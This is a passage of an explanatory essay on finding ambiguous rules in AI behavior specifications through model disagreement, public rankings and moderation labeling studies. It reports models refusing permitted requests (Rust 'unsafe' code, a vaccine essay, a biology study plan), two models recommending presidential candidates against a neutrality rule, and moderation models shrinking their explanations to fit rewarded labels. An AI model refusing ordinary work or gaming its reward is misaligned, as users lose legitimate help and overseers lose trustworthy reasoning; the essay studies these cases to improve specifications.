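| Highest level of disagreement | 9.7% | 19 |

Unlike the tutoring study, this test includes a random comparison group, and choosing cases by disagreement clearly did better than choosing them at random. The result is the most direct evidence that query-by-committee can find weak passages in a behavior document faster than chance.

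About 95 percent of the high-disagreement requests did not meet the test, but some of them can still help a drafter. In one case, a user in a dangerous situation asked how to build self-defense tools. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. The judges found every response compliant. The document apparently set a minimum that all the models met but did not specify that the more helpful refusals were better.

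#### A contradiction

Many of the worst requests were for information that could be dangerous but also had legitimate research uses. An assistant could violate the document's safety restrictions by answering, but would violate the principle "assume best intentions" by refusing.

OpenAI's authority levels resolve some conflicts of this kind. For example, OpenAI lets a user's request for a realistic pirate voice override the guideline against swearing. But the researchers placed both conflicting principles at the platform level, which was the highest at the time, so neither outranked the other.

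Zhang and colleagues called this a direct contradiction, which may be too strong. An assistant could sometimes respect both principles by explaining the general science and leaving out the dangerous steps. The researchers also observed that the document's restrictions did not list the particular risks in these requests. An expert's judgment on whether a given risk belonged on that list would probably do more to resolve the conflict than a new statement about how to balance the two principles.

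#### An ambiguity

The judges' disagreement over one response revealed an unclear passage in the specification. A parent had asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the assistant supplied a detailed outline that left out both. o3 found the response compliant because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet found it non-compliant because omitting two well-established theories made the curriculum less accurate.

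Both readings are reasonable if the document requires accuracy but doesn't specify whether an omission can violate that requirement. The drafters could fix this by adding one sentence that settles the question either way. The disagreement over the pricing request is harder to resolve. The judges flagged both the response that favored equity and the one that favored the market as not objective, and the researchers doubted that such questions always have a truly neutral answer.

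These findings concern the April 2025 text, which OpenAI has since revised several times, so some of the problems may be gone.

### From disagreement to a fault in the text

The test shows that two measurements made by models tend to rise together. The document's wording may be the cause, but that depends on how good the judges were and why the models disagreed.

#### The judges

Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 percent and o3 35.5 percent. Two judges gave the same verdict 72 percent of the time on average, but they would often agree by chance. Fleiss's kappa, a standard measure of agreement among three or more judges, corrects for this:

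κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judges flagged 40 percent of responses overall. Two judges who flagged that share at random would agree on 0.4² + 0.6², or 52 percent, of responses. Kappa is therefore (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.42. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so these judges achieved less than half of the possible improvement over chance.

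The researchers checked the judges' disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the document rather than oversights, which supports the view that its text is unclear. But the main result relies on flags from these same unreliable judges. Some of their disagreement may also come from differences in strictness, since Claude 4 Sonnet flagged far more responses than the other two judges.

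Random mistakes by the judges can't explain why flags on all five responses rose from 0.7 to 9.7 percent, because such mistakes would be equally common at every level of disagreement. A systematic tendency could explain the rise. If judges are stricter about sensitive subjects, and models also differ more on those subjects, flags and disagreement would rise together even where the text was clear.

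Human verdicts could distinguish between these explanations. Experts could judge 100 disputed and 100 undisputed requests without knowing which were which, and record whether the fault lay in the text, the response or the automated judge. Zhang and colleagues suggested adding human feedback in future work.

#### Other causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that models can differ because of their training, and several of their cases show this. Claude Opus 4, but not Claude Sonnet 4, refused a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. The researchers attributed this to an extra filter on Opus 4 that blocks dangerous biology. In another case, larger models refused to write code using "unsafe" types in Rust, a programming language in which "unsafe" is an ordinary technical term. Smaller models treated the request as harmless. New wording in a behavior document would do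 little to prevent either refusal, since one came from a separate filter and the other from a misunderstanding of a word.

Sometimes the rule is clear and a model breaks it. When an undecided voter asked which presidential candidate to choose, GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden and Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris, although any reader of the Model Spec would expect the assistant to stay neutral. The right response is to correct the model without changing the spec.

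Disagreement in a mixed committee also reflects differences between companies. For example, Claude models put more weight on ethical responsibility and OpenAI models on efficiency. Disagreement among models trained to follow one company's document is therefore better evidence for testing that document, which is what the Model Spec test used.

An expert should check whether the imaginary team's draft rule already settles a disputed request before the team rewords the rule because of it. If the rule does settle the request, the problem is in a model or a filter.

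#### Artificial requests

The flag rates apply only to the generated requests, which the language model wrote to force a conflict. Real users may rarely ask anything so finely balanced. A passage that failed on 10 percent of the generated requests might fail on very few real ones, or on many if the conflict is common in practice.

The values behind the requests came from Claude's conversations, so values that Claude seldom expresses were probably tested less. Safety measures also blocked many attempts to generate high-risk requests, which left real biological and chemical threats underrepresented. A team using this method would need another source for cases where a wrong answer could do the most harm.

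### Errors that every model shares

One request in the study was for an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, and every OpenAI model refused it. The refusals appeared to break the Model Spec's provisions that assistants should present perspectives from any point on the opinion spectrum and that no topic is off limits. The Model Spec also included a comparable example, in which the assistant should write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns.

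An expert might still think the models were right to refuse, because the Model Spec also calls for factual accuracy and the scientific evidence is strongly against the essay's thesis. The tobacco example is not a close match, since a business plan for a legal product need not contain any false claims. But the experts still had to decide whether the refusals were right. If they were, the document needed an exception for arguments that contradict well-established evidence; otherwise, the models needed correcting.

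Disagreement sampling would never have selected this case. Five refusals produce almost the same scores, so their standard deviation is close to zero. Weighted k-center doesn't help, because it multiplies distance by disagreement, so a unanimous request has a priority of zero however unusual it is.

Such cases could make up a large share of the problems. Suppose one in ten random requests produces high disagreement. Among 1,000 requests, the judges would flag all five responses to about 11 of them. About five of these would be among the 100 high-disagreement requests and six among the other 900. Disagreement sampling would find the five quickly and miss the six, even though high-disagreement requests are several times more likely to have a problem.

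Adding models from other companies would reveal the vaccine case only if one of them wrote the essay, and models from different companies share many errors. A team also cannot treat unanimity as a warning sign, because most unanimous answers to ordinary requests will be correct. All twelve models refused more often when a request involved a risk of child grooming, and that shared caution is probably correct too.

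To find errors that the models share, a team has to compare their answers with something other than each other, such as the written rule. A judge model can make that comparison for every response, including those on which the models agree. This kind of check flagged the vaccine refusals. If it flagged every response to 0.7 percent of the team's 100,000 requests, the experts could read a sample of the roughly 700 candidates. However, a judge trained on similar material may mark a wrong refusal as correct.

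The random audit sample doesn't depend on any model's output, but if 0.7 percent of undisputed requests have a problem, 50 random adjudications have only about a 30 percent chance of including at least one. A third option is to ask people what they would want from the assistant and compare their answers with the document.

### Comparing the document with public judgments

OpenAI took this third approach in its collective alignment project. Staff picked subjects on which they expected people to differ, rather than choosing prompts by model uncertainty. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study from OpenAI, lists twelve principles from the February 2025 Model Spec that provided these subjects, including fairness, objectivity, empathy and the limits on erotica and political manipulation. The prompts were artificial but based on realistic situations.

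About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. For each prompt, a participant read four responses, ranked them and explained the ranking. Three represented different realistic opinions about the best answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Each person judged 5 to 20 prompts without reading the Model Spec.

OpenAI then gave the same four responses to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, which ranked them according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this Model Spec Ranker about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The vaccine essay is close to the last area, so a comparison with public judgments may expose problems that a committee of similar models would miss.

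The 80 percent figure may overstate how well the text matches public opinion. OpenAI noted that the ranker's earlier training had included data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the document. Where the text was vague, the ranker could have relied on what people usually prefer. A different model might also have produced different rankings from the same text.

#### Who made the decision

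The public rankings served as evidence, but OpenAI's internal reviewers decided what to change. The research team first used two methods to turn the largest disagreements between participants and the ranker into proposals.

In the automated version, a reasoning model studied the gaps and proposed new wording, and the team kept proposals that brought the ranker closer to the participants. This resembles rewriting rules to reduce disagreement among models, but the target was human judgment. In the other version, a researcher read the participants' rankings and reasons and wrote proposals, and a model then checked whether the reasons supported them. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want the assistant to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated version missed. But no researcher could read everything if there were many more participants.

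The internal reviewers weighed these proposals against safety policy, planned product changes, and risks that a participant judging one response might not consider, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI was less willing to change rules at the higher authority levels. It did not ask the participants whether the final wording expressed what they meant.

#### What changed in the text

OpenAI distinguished changes of principle from clarifications, where participants wanted what OpenAI had already meant the document to say. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the project, reproduces one adopted clarification. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. Under the same condition, the new text allows political content for an unspecified or broad audience on any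 topic, including a specific politician, party or campaign.

The word "general" probably caused the disagreement. One reader could take it to mean content for a general audience, while another could think it excluded a speech about a named candidate.

According to OwnYourAI, OpenAI did not adopt two proposals with considerable public support. Many participants wanted more political content tailored to individuals, but the company considered the risk of mass targeting too high. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI already intended to allow but postponed until it had better safeguards. In both cases, the survey found a real gap between public opinion and the document's current rules, but OpenAI kept the rules for reasons that no set of rankings could have provided.

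#### Collecting reasons as well as rankings

OpenAI has continued this work. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback methods it is investing in. In January 2026, Hitzig and colleagues released the participants' own criteria for good answers. For each prompt, participants had rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, with nearly 17 participants per prompt on average.

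To test the criteria, the researchers asked 982 people to rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. When two responses had different scores under the criteria, individual raters preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The scores matched the group's combined ranking on about 75 percent of pairs. The criteria therefore predict the group's combined ranking much better than they predict one person's preferences.

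The dataset has a full version and a short one, which keeps at most four popular and compatible criteria per prompt. On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants on average favored two criteria that conflict. One was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and the other was to include relevant Islamic context. The short version includes neither. It is easier to use for scoring a model, but a drafter who read only that version would not learn that people disagreed about whether to mention religion.

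## Reports from moderation systems in use

Companies that moderate online content have run versions of the active learning cycle on real traffic for years. Their reports show that a selection rule can find rare violations quickly, and that a company can keep using the cycle as its policies change. But most reports measure classifier accuracy or the frequency of violations, not whether a written policy became clearer.

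### Similarities to writing guidance for an assistant

Moderators, like the imaginary team, apply a written policy to far more cases than experts can read. *A human-ML collaboration framework for improving video content reviews*, by Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, describes Google reviewers who must apply hundreds of fine-grained policies to long videos in limited time. Many of the definitions are ambiguous, and Google adds new policies as problems arise, such as one on opposition to Covid vaccines. In the experiments, 400 generalists reviewed videos, and the decisions of 150 reviewers with more experience counted as the correct answers.

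Expert labels are slow to produce at Meta as well. According to the trade news site PPC Land, Meta's policy staff first label several hundred examples of a new problem. Reviewers then train for about two months before they produce several hundred labels a week, and each label goes through more than one round of review. Expanding the first few hundred labels to several thousand takes months and raises the cost about tenfold.

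A moderator, though, usually judges a finished post, mainly on whether it breaks a rule. Guidance for an assistant also has to cover what the assistant should do instead, and a refusal can be as bad for the user as a wrong answer. In the pad thai case, knowing that the assistant shouldn't ignore the allergy doesn't settle whether it should add the note or ask first.

Moderators also use selection mainly to find rare violations, whereas the team wants to find requests that its rule doesn't settle. A death threat may be very rare and still be an obvious violation. A selection method that finds many more threats would help train a classifier, but it might not show a drafter anything to fix in the rule.

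### OpenAI's mixture of cases

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained an early moderation classifier. In a sample of user prompts, only 0.04 percent involved self-harm and 0.017 percent involved hateful threats. At the self-harm rate, 200 randomly chosen prompts would have about an 8 percent chance of including even one such prompt.

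OpenAI's system drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information and scored each item with the latest classifier. It then chose items for labeling in three ways:

- It picked some at random, so that part of the training data would resemble ordinary traffic.
- It picked some at random from those with high scores, which were likely violations.
- It picked some with scores closest to 0.5, using uncertainty sampling.

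The system then adjusted the combined selection so that no one kind of source would dominate it. OpenAI changed the mixture over time, depending on which categories most needed improvement.

To test the mixture, Markov and colleagues first trained two classifiers on the same 6,000 public examples. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 production items and added about 2,000 of them to the training data. They used the mixture to select items for one classifier and chose items at random for the other. The table shows how often the selected items belonged to each category.

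| Category | Random selection | OpenAI's mixture | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |
| Any violation | 3.4% | About 40% | 12 |

In a round of 2,000 labels, random selection would find about two examples of self-harm and the mixture about 37. The classifier trained on the mixture also improved more in every category, and up to ten times as much in rare ones.

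This is a comparison with random selection on production traffic, which few company reports provide. But it doesn't show how much uncertainty sampling contributed, because Markov and colleagues tested the mixture as a whole. The items with high scores may account for most of the violations. The researchers called their strategy quite simple, did not try diversity selection because of the computation it required, and left a comparison of selection rules to future work. The classifier was a small GPT model, so the gain may differ with current language models, which can apply a written policy without first being trained on examples.

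#### Checking the annotators

OpenAI found that random audits of its annotators were not very useful. Since nearly 97 percent of random items were safe, an annotator who labeled everything "safe" would have agreed with the auditor almost every time. OpenAI instead audited 10 items per category that annotators had labeled as violations and 10 that the classifier rated more than 50 percent likely to be violations. The first group revealed false alarms, and the second revealed some of the violations that annotators had missed.

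This kind of audit is efficient, but it can't reveal a violation that both the annotator and the classifier missed.

OpenAI also looked for wrong labels in its training data. It split the data in half, trained a classifier on each half, and used each classifier to check the labels in the other half. Auditors reviewed a sample of the labels that conflicted with the classifiers' predictions. If more than 30 percent of the sample was wrong, annotators relabeled all the conflicting cases. The imaginary team could do something similar after revising its rule, by using models to apply the new text to old requests and sending experts the cases where the models' verdicts differ from the old ones.

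OpenAI used disagreement among people more directly, to revise its written instructions. Staff met regularly to discuss ambiguous cases and cases on which outside annotators and internal auditors disagreed, then added clearer definitions and many examples of borderline cases. This is close to what the team wants to do, but Markov and colleagues did not measure how much the revisions improved agreement.

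### Google's pairs of similar ads

Google Research (2025) announced a method for training models to recognize unsafe ads in a post titled *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*. Its example was clickbait, which made up less than 1 percent of ads in production traffic. The method works as follows:

1. A language model receives a description of the unwanted content and labels a large number of ads as clickbait or benign. It has had few or no examples to learn from, so many of its labels may be wrong.
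2. A program groups the ads labeled clickbait into clusters of similar ads, then does the same for the benign ones. Some clickbait clusters overlap with benign clusters.
3. In these areas of overlap, the program picks pairs of very similar ads that the model gave opposite labels.
4. Experts decide the correct label for each ad.
5. Google fine-tunes the model on expert labels, and the cycle repeats until the model's agreement with the experts stops improving.

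According to badmonster's summary, the selected ads are meant to be informative because they lie near the boundary, and diverse because they come from different parts of it.

Pairs of cases could also help people write a rule. Suppose a model labels a case "ask first" when a pregnant user emails a landlord about a broken heater, but "pass on" when a user with insomnia emails a landlord about noise. An expert comparing the two must decide whether the difference between the conditions matters. If it does, the drafters have found a distinction to write down; otherwise, the model has probably misapplied the rule.

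Like other rules based on model predictions, the method misses an error that the model makes on every similar case, because such an error produces no opposite pairs.

#### The size of the reduction

The 10,000-fold reduction in the title of Google's post is the upper figure for production systems. The reduction in the main experiments was smaller, about 220 to 400 times. Those experiments compared about 100,000 crowdsourced labels with 250 to 450 expert labels collected over five or six rounds, according to joejoe1313 (2025), a blogger who summarized the post under the same title.

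A model with 3.25 billion parameters agreed with experts 55 to 65 percent better when trained on the expert labels than when trained on the crowdsourced labels, as measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The improvement is relative, so a 60 percent gain could be a rise from 0.30 to 0.48, which would still be modest agreement, or from 0.50 to 0.80.

The experiments changed the number of labels, the people who provided them and the way Google chose the ads, so the improvement can't be credited to selection alone. Crowdworkers may simply have made too many mistakes. A better test would give the same experts an equal number of ads chosen another way. Random selection would be easy to beat, because 400 random ads would include fewer than four clickbait ads. Drawing half at random from the ads the first model labeled clickbait and half from the rest would show whether finding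 the pairs helped.

Google used expert labels both to train the model and to measure its progress, according to thenote.app's summary of the post. If the ads used for measurement came from the same difficult pairs, the kappa would measure performance near the boundary, not across all ads.

Readers on Hacker News asked how Google represented the ads as embeddings and which clustering method it used. Both choices affect which ads count as similar, so a team couldn't reproduce the selection without knowing them. One commenter who had studied active learning for text classification said that random selection did better in their experiments under equal conditions. This is only a forum comment, but it agrees with many of the replay experiments.

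### Meta's disputed examples

PPC Land's account of slow labeling at Meta comes from *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), which tests ways of training models on three moderation tasks. The paper gives the labeling delays as one reason Meta wants to use fewer examples, but its experiments measured how performance changed with the amount of training data, the number of answers generated per example and the length of training.

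Most of the comparisons were between supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce labeled examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it generates several answers to each example and receives a reward for the better ones. PPC Land reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models fine-tuned on tens of thousands.

The part most relevant to case selection used 677 labeled examples. The researchers asked one model to judge each example several times and sorted the results:

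| Model's answers | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 540 | 80% |
| Mixed | 61 | 9% |
| All wrong | 76 | 11% |

Reinforcement learning on only the 61 mixed examples performed about as well as supervised fine-tuning on full datasets. The researchers described this as a 100-fold improvement in data efficiency. Cutting 677 examples to 61 is only an 11-fold reduction, so the larger figure apparently refers to the bigger datasets used for supervised training. The two setups also differed in both training method and examples. Reinforcement learning on 61 random examples would separate the two effects.

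A team could use this filter on unjudged requests, because finding mixed answers doesn't require labels. But on these real policy questions, it would miss the 76 examples that the model got wrong every time. Those examples outnumbered the mixed ones and made up 12 percent of the 616 on which the model always gave the same answer.

Removing the 76 examples improved Meta's training, possibly because the model could not learn anything useful from them. Someone revising a rule, however, should read them first. When a model always disagrees with the experts, it may be misreading the rule, the rule's wording may not match what the experts mean, or the experts may have mislabeled the example.

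In the same study, when the researchers rewarded only correct labels, the models' explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some were nearly empty. The models increasingly wrote explanations to fit a label instead of reasoning from the content. A classifier's stated reason therefore may not show how it read the rule. Meta improved the results by also rewarding a suitable length and reasoning that applied the policy correctly.

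### Estimating how often violations reach users

A moderation team also needs to know how common violations are. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain how Pinterest estimates this every day. They define prevalence by what people saw:

prevalence = views of violating content / views of all content

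If one violating post had 9,000 views and 99 harmless posts had 1,000 views between them, prevalence would be 90 percent, although only 1 percent of the posts broke a rule.

Because of sampling bias, a queue of uncertain posts can't provide the violation rate in ordinary traffic. In OpenAI's experiment, about 40 percent of the items chosen by its mixture were violations, compared with 3.4 percent of the random ones, so treating the selected items as ordinary traffic would have overestimated the rate about twelvefold. The rate in a queue also changes whenever a company updates its model, even if the content users see stays the same.

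Pinterest therefore gives every post a known chance of selection. In production, the chance is proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. If two posts have equal views and risk scores of 0.9 and 0.01, the first is about 90 times as likely to enter the sample, and inverse-probability weighting then gives it about 1/90 of the second's weight. The small constant gives even the safest-looking posts a chance of being sampled. Posts without a score, which are often new, get a typical score for the day.

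In three policy areas, Pinterest's sampling method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day in each area, typically enough to detect a week-to-week change of 5 to 6.5 percent in prevalence.

Relying too heavily on the risk score makes the estimate worse. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, multiplying views by the score narrowed the margin of error by about 46 percent. Squaring the score narrowed it by about another 15 percent. But raising the score to the fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few posts that were very unlikely to be selected had too much weight in the estimate.

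#### Errors in the labels

A language model does most of Pinterest's labeling, so its mistakes affect the estimate. If r is the share of violations it recognizes and f is the share of harmless content it wrongly flags, then

measured prevalence = r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence)

Suppose 0.1 percent of views go to violations, the model detects 90 percent of them, and it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless content. The measured prevalence is 0.09 + 0.10, or 0.19 percent, nearly twice the true figure. When violations are this rare, false alarms distort the measurement much more than missed violations do. If the true rate were 10 percent, as in the earlier example of the team's draft rule, the measured prevalence would be 9.1 percent, and almost all the error would come from missed violations.

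A company that knows both error rates can reverse the formula:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

To estimate those rates, Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers as an audit. Dobi and colleagues note that the human checks must use the same sampling design as the labels, because the model may make more mistakes on popular or risky posts.

Confirming a small error rate takes many checks. If people review 3,000 random harmless posts and find no false alarms, the rate is probably below 0.1 percent. With 200 verdicts, the imaginary team could only conclude that the rate was probably below 1.5 percent.

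Pinterest also tests its labelers on a separate set of cases that policy experts have judged. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes this "golden set" as a benchmark for human reviewers and language models. Results on the set show whether a labeler applies the policy as the experts would, but not how common violations are.

#### From the estimate back to the policy

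Pinterest's random human checks and its prevalence sample also help it find unclear passages in its policies. If widely viewed violations keep appearing in the sample, experts examine them and decide whether the policy is ambiguous, a new kind of threat has emerged, or the model has made a mistake. If the policy is ambiguous, Pinterest clarifies it and revises the model's prompt.

Day-to-day changes in Pinterest's estimates often came from ambiguous cases and shifts in what people were posting, not from too small a sample. Labeling more posts then did not make the figures more convincing, and Pinterest had to improve the prompt or ask people to check particular cases.

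Pinterest stores each label with the version of the policy, prompt and model that produced it. When the policy changes, Pinterest can relabel older samples to keep its figures comparable. If the team recorded the same information with its verdicts, it could immediately see which ones relied on text it later removed.

Another moderation study shows why improvements need testing on ordinary traffic. Deodhar and colleagues tested software that suggested to Google's reviewers which parts of a video might break a rule. A new version raised the share of violations that reviewers caught by 14.3 percent on videos for which the software had suggestions, but by only 5.6 percent on a sample of all live traffic.

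### Paying people to find confident errors

Finding a rare confident error by random sampling may take thousands of labels. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost tried a faster approach in *Beat the Machine* (2015). They asked people to look for cases that a classifier would get wrong and paid them more when the classifier was more confident in its mistake. This gave people a reason to ignore the cases near the decision boundary that uncertainty sampling would select, and to search for cases that the model would never have flagged as doubtful.

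The participants found more errors than the usual methods of testing a model did, including many more that the model had made with confidence. The errors also tended to belong to whole areas that the model had missed rather than being isolated, so finding one may lead a team to many others.

OpenAI's staff found similar errors when they tried to make the moderation classifier fail. It gave high hate scores to text containing a "#", probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets. An earlier version had labeled the phrase "black women" hateful with high confidence. In response, OpenAI added 69,000 artificial training examples, including pairs that aimed the same insult at a group of people and at an object such as a blanket. These examples raised the classifier's score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect.

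The imaginary team could offer a reward for any realistic request on which all six judges agree but the experts disagree with them. For example, a user might ask the assistant to fill in the dietary section of a wedding invitation when the context includes messages about treatment for an eating disorder. All six judges might choose "pass on" because the section is about food, while the experts might choose "ask first".

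Every submission needs an expert's verdict, so the search uses some of the same budget. People look for the kinds of error they can imagine, and the errors they find can't be used to estimate how common such errors are. It is also harder to tell who has beaten the machine when a rule is unsettled. On a request like the table for six, a participant could win only because the case went to an expert who held the minority view.

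### What company reports leave out

Among these training studies, only OpenAI's made a comparison with random selection. Google's baseline used different labelers, and Meta's used a different training method. None of the companies compared a policy revised using selected cases with one revised using random cases, so their results provide little evidence about whether uncertainty sampling helps people write better rules.

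Readers often can't tell how well a system performs, because companies report improvements without the starting point. Deodhar and colleagues gave their results as relative changes. A 10 percent gain in precision, the share of flagged videos that break a rule, could be an increase from 50 to 55 percent or from 80 to 88 percent. Pinterest withholds the actual prevalence of violations in sensitive areas, and Dobi and colleagues supply a simulation instead. Outsiders can use it to check the statistical method but not Pinterest's figures.

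Activity figures can be even harder to interpret. Google reports in *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* that it acted on more than four times as many user reports in 2025 as in 2024. Better detection could explain the increase, but so could a rise in harmful ads or mistaken removals.

These published results probably make active learning look more reliable than it is, because a company has little reason to publish a selection rule that did no better than random selection. The reports do include some failures, such as Markov and colleagues' finding that adding large amounts of poorly labeled artificial data made OpenAI's classifier worse.

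The companies' own employees carried out all of these moderation studies, usually on data that nobody else can examine. OpenAI released a public test set but kept its production data private for legal and privacy reasons. If a company let an outside group draw its own random sample and have independent experts judge it, the group could check such results without publishing any user data.
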